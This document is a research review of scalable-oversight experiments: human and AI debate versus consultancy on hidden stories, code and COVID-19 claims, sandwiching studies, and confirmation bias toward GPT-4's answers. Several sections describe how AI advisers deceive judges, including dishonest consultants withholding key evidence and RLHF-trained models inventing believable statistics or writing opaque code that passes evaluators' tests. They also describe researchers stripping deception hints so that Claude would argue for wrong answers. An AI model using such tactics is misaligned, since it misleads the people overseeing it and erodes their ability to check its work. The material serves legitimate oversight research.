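In 13 of the 25 consultancies, the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. A judge can ask for passages that support the other answer, but the consultant can say there are none. Participants found it sometimes helped to ask for longer versions of quotes, or for parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned.

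The researchers conclude that debate has more room to improve than consultancy, since better debaters would miss less evidence, while better consultants would hide more of it. The two best judges, both researchers on the project, got all 36 of their debates right, which suggests careful judging can remove many of the mistakes. But the researchers acknowledge that stronger debaters would also be better at lying.

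Some mistakes were due to the questions rather than the judge. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called 10% of the questions a toss-up and thought the official answer was probably or definitely wrong for another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who had read the story would match the official answers only about 92.5% of the time.

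"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" also compares human and AI experts to argue that debate gets better as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. Judges' accuracy was 78% in debates with GPT-4 and 84% in debates with people, while in consultancies it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. But neither difference is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. GPT-4 was particularly bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, they reached the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest, and it sometimes revealed the correct answer when a judge asked it to summarise the story. It also repeated itself more than people did, with 35% of the quoted text in AI debates having already appeared, compared with 3% in human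 debates.

### What the consultancy baseline measures

Because a consultant is equally likely to be defending the right or the wrong answer, a judge's accuracy is the average of two numbers:

accuracy = ½ × (share of truthful consultants believed) + ½ × (share of lying consultants disbelieved)

Suppose half of advisers lie, and a judge believes truthful advisers 90% of the time and lying ones 50% of the time. The judge is right in 90% of sessions with a truthful adviser and 50% of sessions with a lying one, so overall accuracy is 70%. A judge who believes 90% of advisers whether or not they lie is right only 50% of the time.

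Human judges in the NYU study were close to the first example. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges believed about 88% of the honest ones, so most of their mistakes came from believing dishonest consultants.

Debate makes that mistake less likely in two ways. An opponent can expose a lie, which is how debate is supposed to work. The judge also hears a case for each answer and can't believe both, so a tendency to trust whoever is speaking no longer favours the liar. Comparing debate with consultancy counts both effects in debate's favour. This matters most when the judge is gullible. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the NYU group's research, an AI judge in a later study believed its consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would have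 with a more sceptical judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two effects with a baseline called double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other and the judge reads both. When each side has only one turn, this looks the same as a debate to the judge, and the formats differ only in how the models learned to argue. Judges were equally accurate in both formats before training, but more accurate afterwards with the models trained for debate. Those debaters were AI systems, and the 2023 study with human debaters did not test double consultancy. The closest human evidence is the single-turn study, where reading two independent arguments made judges no more accurate than reading the quotes alone.

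The even split also understates the judges' accuracy under consultancy if advisers are usually right. The NYU judges were right about 88% of the time when the adviser defended the correct answer and about 60% when the adviser defended the wrong one. If the adviser defended the correct answer nine times out of ten, the judges would be right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%), slightly more often than in the human debates. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the arguments would be right 90% of the time. An overseer who can't check the adviser's record can't know that this is safe, which is the reason for assuming the worst. But under that assumption, a ten-point gain over consultancy doesn't predict the gain over ordinary training by human feedback. *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post, proposes training the adviser to be as convincing as possible and then letting it choose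 which answer to defend.

Consultancy also doesn't show how well the judge would do without any expert. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* adds a baseline in which the judge answers the question without help. The NYU researchers would have learned little from this baseline, since judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They would have learned more by adding judges who saw the debaters' quotes but none of their arguments. In 2022 such judges did at least as well as those who read everything, and the later NYU study can't show whether that had changed.

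### Why the 2022 and 2023 results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that a side-by-side comparison is useful:

| | Single-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Michael and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgement | only the experts' quotes |
| Exchange | one argument per side | one argument and one reply per side | as many rounds as the judge wanted |
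| Judge can ask questions | no | no | yes |
| Debaters | freelance writers | freelance writers | mostly university debaters |
| Judges | crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | the same people as the debaters |
| Comparison | story and quotes, no arguments | story and quotes, no arguments | a single consultant |

The results are consistent because the studies made different comparisons. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotes and some time with the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether adding a second expert helps a judge who otherwise hears from only one. The 2022 judges who read arguments did well compared with guessing, with around 70% right in the single-turn study, but they did no better than judges who had the same material without the arguments.

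A shortage of time probably isn't the main reason for the earlier failures. In pilots of the single-turn study, whether the limit was 60, 90 or 120 seconds made little difference to judges who had arguments, and in the main study half of those judges finished within 57 seconds. Even five minutes didn't help in the two-turn study. Access to the story could still matter, because a judge who can search it for the answer has less need to weigh the arguments. Michael and colleagues suspect this is part of the explanation.

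Feedback alone doesn't explain the difference either. The single-turn judges found out after every question whether they had been right, and improved by about four percentage points with practice. But they improved about equally with and without arguments, so they weren't learning to use the arguments. The NYU participants got richer feedback through regular meetings to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

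The two-turn study rules out the idea that any reply at all is enough, but debaters may still behave better when the judge can always ask for another round. In a fixed exchange, the last speaker can lie without fear of an answer, and Michael and colleagues think open-ended debates discouraged this. Their data can't test this idea, because judges chose when to stop and presumably stopped sooner on easy questions. The best evidence for letting judges speak is also informal. In the group's pilots in which judges couldn't speak, debaters repeated the same points, judges stayed confused about basic facts, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overrated their own case.

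The sessions with GPT-4 partly test the effect of skill. Debate did no better than consultancy in them, despite the hidden story, the judge's questions and the unlimited rounds, so those features don't guarantee an advantage when the experts argue badly. But GPT-4's poor lying also made its consultancies easier to judge, so the lack of an advantage may be due as much to the consultancy baseline as to the debates. Separating skill from format would require running the 2022 format with the university debaters, or the 2023 format with the freelance writers.

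### Lies the debaters may not have found

The high accuracy in human debates may be partly due to mistakes by the dishonest debaters. Michael and colleagues say their debaters may have missed strong ways of lying or given up too easily. This is a general problem with human stand-ins, but it is especially hard to check for here. A researcher can find evidence that an honest debater missed by reading the story, but to show that a liar missed a better lie, the researcher has to invent that lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

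The obfuscated arguments that had stopped the OpenAI team also didn't appear in the study, but this is mildly reassuring at best. The honest debater had the whole story and could answer a false claim with a quote, whereas the physics debaters often had nothing comparable to point to. Unlike the OpenAI team, Michael and colleagues also had not set out to find the hardest cases.

They concluded that finding the best dishonest strategies would take much more practice and competition than they could organise with people, and might become practical only with AI debaters. The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used AI debaters and human judges, again with questions from QuALITY.

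## Human judges of debates between AI systems

Each human debate at NYU took about two hours of people's time in total. A language model writes an argument in seconds, so researchers can run many more debates. They can also vary how persuasive the debaters are by switching to a stronger model or letting a model choose the best of several drafts.

Debate experiments need a dishonest debater that lies well, but companies train commercial models to be honest. GPT-4 had lied badly in the NYU sessions. If a model gives up whenever it has to defend a wrong answer, judges will always be right and the experiment will reveal nothing about debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and rewording their instructions didn't stop them.

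This is one reason Akbir Khan and colleagues returned to the science fiction stories in QuALITY. A long story usually contains some lines that make a wrong answer look right, so a model can defend that answer with real quotes. They also gave both debaters the same instructions, because a model told that its answer is wrong is more likely to give up.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

The debaters and consultants in the main experiment were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument. Another copy, which hadn't seen the story, read each draft next to a placeholder speech in which the opponent only claimed to be right. The debate used the draft that led this copy to give the debater's answer the highest probability of being correct.

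In one example, a debater argued that a story's narrator doesn't regard a man called Gorb as a hero. The scoring copy was 99.98% confident in this answer after one draft and 95.4% after another, so the first draft was better. Because the scoring didn't depend on which answer was correct, both sides got the same help, and the method could also work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Each debate had three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so that judges could read the same amount in both formats. The judges couldn't see the story and were instructed to trust only verified quotes.

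Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a data-labeling company, and kept 21 after a trial period. They chose people who explained their verdicts well and tended to agree with other judges. They ignored how often people were right because nobody could check that in real use.

They also chose questions more strictly than the NYU group had. They kept a question only if everyone who read the story without a time limit chose the official answer and called the question unambiguous, and fewer than half of the hurried readers got it right. This should have removed many of the doubtful questions that had limited accuracy at NYU.

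### 88% with debate, 78% with one consultant

In the main test, the judges chose the correct answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Without any help, they were right 60% of the time, but this was in a separate run on 24 other questions, so debate's 28-point gain is only approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same 47 questions. It rests on 953 judgements made by 21 people, which carry less information than 953 independent judgements would.

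At NYU, debate with GPT-4 had been no more accurate than consultancy, but the comparison was so small that the data were barely consistent with a true ten-point advantage for debate. The extra drafts probably don't explain why Khan and colleagues got a different result, because debate already did better than consultancy in the first of their seven preparatory experiments, where they used GPT-4 without choosing among drafts.

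Half of the debates were interactive, so the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. In the others, the judge only read the finished transcript. Accuracy was the same in both. This is surprising, because both OpenAI's researchers and the NYU group had come to believe that judges need to speak. Interaction may not have helped because the questions were unusually clear, unlike the one about P and BPP that OpenAI's judges had misunderstood.

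The corresponding test for consultancy was less clean because, when the human judge only read the transcript, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the consultant questions in the judge's place. Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy in both versions, but the difference was only barely significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.001 in the transcript-only version).

The judges also stated their confidence, up to a maximum of 95%. When they only read the debate, 65% of their verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of these were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, the remaining verdicts were right about 77% of the time. Judges of debates were underconfident on average, unlike those at NYU, though the 95% limit also made overconfidence harder to express.

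Pooling several judges' verdicts also helped. When the researchers added up the confidence that different judges placed in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Different judges must often have made different mistakes, perhaps because some paid closer attention or because the debaters argued better on some occasions. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

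The researchers read the transcript for every wrong verdict. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. Inattentive judges contributed to 25% of these debates' wrong verdicts. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the important evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The main causes were the same in the NYU study.

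### Whether persuasive debaters help people

The evidence that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers comes mainly from model judges. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models, varying the number of drafts and whether another model criticised a draft. The debaters competed in a tournament and received Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. The ratings measure persuasiveness, regardless of which answers are correct.

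GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge rose with the debaters' ratings but fell as consultants became more persuasive. Choosing among drafts improved both sides of a debate, especially the side with the correct answer, whereas it helped consultants more when they had the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. But this would be just as true of debaters, so the difference is presumably due to having an opponent.

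To see whether human judges show the same pattern, the researchers ran an extra experiment with two models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 with 16 drafts, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had 79 with four, and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 had −60 with 16. People judged less accurately when either weaker model debated. This fits the pattern, but persuasiveness may not be the cause, because a stronger model also understands the story better and finds better quotes.

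People were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, although model judges would favour Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time, given the gap of 139 points. The researchers conclude that people and models find different things persuasive. In all the experiments with versions of GPT-4, people who only read the debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time, whether or not the debaters chose among drafts. Since every experiment had new questions, the researchers could have missed a small effect. But for human judges, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the search for persuasive drafts.

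That search also targeted what convinces GPT-4-Turbo. If debaters instead learned to persuade people directly, they might discover the rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested, which exploits judges' biases and could help the dishonest side as much as the honest one.

### Non-programmers judging code

In 2024, Sam Bowman's group at NYU tried to create a skill gap instead of hiding a text. People who had never programmed saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the code would produce. If they could reliably judge debates about the code, that would be some evidence that human experts could supervise systems that understand things no human does.

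The group compared debate with consultancy. The judges could also search the web, though they visited fewer than one site per session on average.

The group also used consultancy to check whether an AI system could exploit the judge's ignorance in their setup, which is the danger that debate is supposed to remove. If it could, dishonest consultants should often succeed, and judge accuracy with consultancy should be low.

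The group ran two small pilots, each with five judges who had already taken part in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions. The first used fairly easy code and GPT-4-Turbo.

One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". For the input "Hello world", the answer is 0, but a consultant who had to defend 1 claimed that the text met the condition through a "conceptual logic embedded within the function". The judge kept asking for a real justification and decided that the consultant was lying. In a debate about another function, the dishonest debater called its own answer implausible. One judge found the answer by working through the code, so even the skill gap was smaller than planned.

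For the second pilot, the group used harder code and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. The model refused to help if its instructions contained hints of deception, so the group removed them. They also gave the debaters a step-by-step record of what the code did. Another copy of the model altered the dishonest side's record to support the wrong output. The arguments improved only slightly, and one dishonest consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5.

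The honest side made mistakes too. One consultant correctly said that a function's output was 2, but supported this with a list of intermediate values in which one entry was infinity instead of 4. The judge believed the consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge asked. The judge had only this consistency to go by, and a persistent liar could have been just as consistent.

The group dropped the project in this form. Judges had done so well with consultancy that its members didn't think the setting was a valid test, so they didn't count the outcome as a negative result for debate. On easy code, the models couldn't argue competently for a wrong output, and on harder code, both sides made too many mistakes. The group thought a model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests might lie better. AI companies sometimes have such models, but the university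 group would have had to make its own by training an existing model further.

Better programming ability would remove only one of these problems. Even if both models understood the code perfectly, the dishonest one would still have to defend an output that a careful reader could disprove by following each step. It would need a case too complicated for the judge to follow, or an error too subtle to notice, and it would have to be willing to present it.

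### Claims about COVID-19

Judges answering questions about an old science fiction story have no reason to prefer one answer before the debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues instead chose a topic on which many people already had strong views. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They selected the claims using a language model and six of the nine criteria for a good task from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, then reviewed the results by hand.

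The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then took part in three rounds of either a debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or a consultancy with a single copy. Afterwards, they answered again. The models had relevant sources to cite, and judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

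After debates, judges were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% before. After consultancies, they were right 60.0% of the time, slightly down from 61.4%. The reported ten-point advantage for debate is the difference between the two final accuracies. But judges in the debate sessions were already 1.8 points more accurate before reading anything, so the difference in how much accuracy changed is closer to eight points.

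The last two columns of the following table show the share of all sessions in which a judge abandoned a correct answer and the share in which a judge corrected a wrong one. Some of these shares are calculated from other published figures.

| Judges' views | Format | Right before | Right after | Abandoned a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
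| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 among sceptics. The 4.7-point difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before the sessions began. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

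Debate also corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy. Its whole advantage came from judges keeping answers that were already correct. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up in about half of the sessions (46 of 76 with mainstream judges and 25 of 64 with sceptics). The sceptics may have been warier of AI advisers in general, though they accepted correct advice almost as often as mainstream judges did. The paper interprets the results as showing that disagreement with a consultant often made judges resist, but judges changed their minds in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them.

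GPT-4o was evidently good at misleading judges about COVID-19. Judges finished with the wrong answer in 63% of sessions when the dishonest consultant was GPT-4o, compared with 40% when it was a human at NYU. Part of the difference arose because some judges of the COVID-19 claims already believed the wrong answer.

Judges were overconfident in both formats, but less so after debates. The study measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, only slightly worse than the judges in debates. Judges could also report being less than 50% sure of the answer they had just chosen from two, so it is doubtful that all of them treated the scale as a probability.

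A version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference adds claims about climate change. In that version, debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

### Why debate helped more in some studies

The three experiments differ in several respects at once:

| | Hidden stories | Code | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge lacked | the text | programming skill | knowledge of the research |
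| Evidence the judge could check | verified quotes | the code itself, and web searches | citations of sources |
| Views beforehand | none likely | none likely | mainstream or sceptical |
| Judges | 21, selected and trained | 5 from the story experiments | 68, selected for their beliefs |
| Accuracy with debate | 88% | too few sessions to measure | 70% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 78% | high | 60% |

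Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment with stories, in the experiment with COVID-19 claims, and in Michael and colleagues' study with human debaters. But judges were wrong more often with consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment, so the same gain reduced mistakes by only about 25% there, compared with about 45% in the experiment with stories.

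Judges started at almost the same accuracy, 60% on the stories and about 62% on the COVID-19 claims. A single adviser who lied half the time raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the stories but didn't improve it on the claims. The most likely reason is that the story judges saw verified quotes. Even a liar's quotes really do come from the story, and a liar who can't find good ones looks weak. A citation only identifies the source of a claim, so the judge still has to decide whether the research supports it, which takes some of the knowledge the judge lacks.

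Khan and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they varied the evidence for a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was less accurate when the debaters couldn't quote the story, and more accurate when it saw the quotes without the arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right.

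Prior beliefs are a weaker explanation, at least in the form Rahman and colleagues tested. Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate before the sessions and gained equally from debate. Many of the claims were too specific for a judge's general view of the pandemic to settle. For example, a judge could believe that masks work without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

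The judges' confidence seems to matter more. In debates, judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it 62% of the time if they had low confidence in it and 33% if they had high confidence. Judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study also corrected their mistakes, in debates about technologies too obscure for most people to have opinions on. But people who are confident in a wrong answer may be facing a more misleading claim, so comparing high- and low-confidence judges can't isolate the effect of their beliefs.

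The judges' experience could also explain part of the difference. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had spent weeks on similar questions before the main test, and the researchers had removed those whose explanations were poor. Rahman and colleagues had to choose judges based on their opinions, and most judged only a handful of debates. Nobody has tested the same judges on both tasks.

The type of gap affected how well a model could lie, which the code experiment's designers hadn't intended. A model can defend a false answer about a story or a body of research with mostly true statements, by quoting suggestive lines or citing findings selectively. A piece of code has one correct output, so any step-by-step argument for a different output must contain a false step. A model defending a wrong output has to state that step outright or avoid explaining it, and the non-programmers noticed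 both.

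## Non-experts supervising a single AI adviser

In the debate experiments, someone always had to argue for a wrong answer. People who use AI systems usually have a single adviser that picks its own answer, is right most of the time and gives no sign when it is wrong. Other experiments put participants in this position and test whether they can do better than always believing the adviser.

### The sandwiching design

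Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such experiments in 2021 and called it sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get the model to do the task reliably, using any method that doesn't rely on the experts or on anything the experts have already written. When the ordinary people think they have succeeded, the experts score the result.

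In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The participants might ask the same question in many ways and accept an answer only if it stays the same. They can't find out whether this works until doctors check the advice.

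*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a full research programme that would use this design. If the experts find mistakes, the researchers change the method and the participants start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to score a system that outperforms every expert. The method could be debate, retraining the model, or just talking to it.

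### Talking to an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first such experiment in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the official answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. One group of five people answered exam questions from MMLU. Another group of five answered questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes per question, too little time to read a story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 different ones alone.

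The model was an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters. Nobody had told it to mislead anyone, but it made things up and was poor at arithmetic. To work around this, the participants asked for facts and definitions before asking for the answer to an exam question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early on. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for a supporting quote and checked whether it was in the text.

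| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method without a person | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On average, the eight people working with the model were about ten points more accurate than the model at its best, and their lead over people working alone was larger. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), because the design needs people who know less than the model. The exclusion makes sense, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

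The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second half of the questions. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

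The experiment showed that researchers could run a sandwiching study with existing models and questions. Its figures are now of historical interest, because newer models answer most MMLU questions correctly and there is little gap between their accuracy and an expert's.

### Did they supervise the model or copy it?

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts and reanalysed them in *Confirmation bias*. Participants who answered an exam question correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when participants hadn't consulted the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

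The number of messages is weak evidence for this, since people presumably talk longer about questions they find hard. But a rough calculation also supports it. Suppose participants either knew the answer to an exam question or guessed among the four options. To get 57.2% right alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they answered those themselves and copied the model on the rest, with the model also right 57.2% of the time on those, they would score 75.6%, compared with the 75.4% they did score. The match is partly luck, but a person could have reached this score without ever noticing a mistake by the model.

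For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual result. The reanalysis also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the stories. Participants could check the model's quotes against the text in this task, so they may have done some real supervision.

Accepting the model's answer when in doubt works as long as people know things the model doesn't. As models improve, there are fewer such things, and a person adds nothing on the questions where they simply accept the model's answer.

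### Training a model on approval

An unreliable assistant from 2022 made mistakes, but nobody had trained it to get them past its users. In consultancy experiments, experts assigned to lie stood in for a model that had learned to do so through RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with RLHF and measured how this affected the people judging it.

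One small model answered questions about QuALITY stories and another solved programming problems. Each had about seven billion parameters. People judged each model's answers from before and after the training, without knowing which version had written them. For the stories, 35 people, including teachers, writers and editors, saw the text, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code.

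Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the story model, each rewarded by a second model. One reward model was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate study, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two AI systems. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot, people had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, 34 on average.

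The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
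| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their errors rose by much more than their approval did, so they must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepted more wrong ones.

Participants put in at least as much effort when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the stories with both the trained and untrained models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained story model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and no longer switched sides halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs often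 passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet the students' tests caught errors only in the untrained model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. So the problem seems to have come from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

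This result is more direct evidence about RLHF than experiments with human liars. Someone paid to defend a wrong answer knows that it is wrong and chooses how to hide it. Researchers used such people because they expected training on approval to make a model equally convincing when it is wrong. Here, the training had this effect even though nobody asked for deception or explicitly rewarded it.

The study also gives a reason not to treat deliberate and accidental deception as the same thing. In earlier research, a detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the model trained with easy tests. A model that has learned to write convincing programs may have no internal sign that a particular one is wrong.

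The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators of the stories were wrong more than 40% of the time to begin with. The programming model learned from the researchers' imitation of human checking rather than from human ratings, although its reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other. Three minutes is also short for a text of 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but real reviewers hurry too. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case in which the defendant never responded to the lawsuit.

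### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered up to 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, a constructed language.

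Participants first said how likely each answer was. Next, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. They then did their own research, for which they couldn't use AI systems, and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

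Those who got the research questions were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. The difference could easily be due to chance, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without reading it.

The research questions were part of the problem. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions for the twelve wrong answers were likely to point a layperson in a useful direction. Following the others took up time and could turn up true but irrelevant facts.

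The study found the bias in participants' confidence judgements. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after researching it. Many who found no contrary evidence took that as support for the answer. One participant, who admitted not understanding a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

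This reasoning has some merit. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 30% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Someone who searches and finds nothing should then be about 81% confident in the answer. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%, because confidence in the exposed ones would drop to zero. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose.

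Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief. The questions may also have caused it. There were only twelve wrong answers, and the websites that participants found may have been misleading about the same points that GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a large group that looked into the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

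In an extended version of *Confirmation bias*, ten people researched the questions with no AI system and got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. The top two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the bottom two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's advice held anyone back, but their scores do show that some laypeople could find most of the answers in the time available.

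Money didn't remove the bias either. The last 39 participants were promised $15 for each correct answer, and they too grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research.

### Helping a judge who already has an opinion

Judges in the COVID-19 study brought their own opinions to the debate, whereas people in these experiments got theirs from the AI system. Recchia and colleagues expect this to be common in practice, because an overseer will often know or be able to guess what a model has claimed. Someone checking whether a very capable model is trustworthy may start out believing that it is, because it is often right about other things. An oversight method that works for a judge without an opinion may fail for a judge who already has one.

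An earlier experiment by the same group tested one remedy with 192 participants. Each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had correctly answered three of the four when asked directly beforehand. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a single round of debate.

In the extended version, people who hadn't seen the two arguments raised the odds they gave the model's original answer by a factor of about five, compared with about three for people who had. When that answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were more likely to choose the right one, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that wasn't significant. Always accepting the model's original answer would have given 75%.

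Participants overcame the model's original mistake in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. A model that made the same mistake consistently, or lied carefully, would have been much harder to catch.

Overseers who receive research questions after the AI's answer can easily treat them as a list of things to confirm. Arguments for both sides at least give the judge a reason to consider that the answer might be wrong. Overseers could also commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants in both experiments did this, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect them when they knew little about the subject.

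### When the adviser is usually right

Unlike most debate studies, these experiments compare the person's accuracy with the AI's own, which shows whether the person adds anything. A judge who always believes the adviser scores only 50% in ordinary consultancy, but 75% when the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges, using any oversight method, had done better than they would have by always accepting a leading model's own answers.

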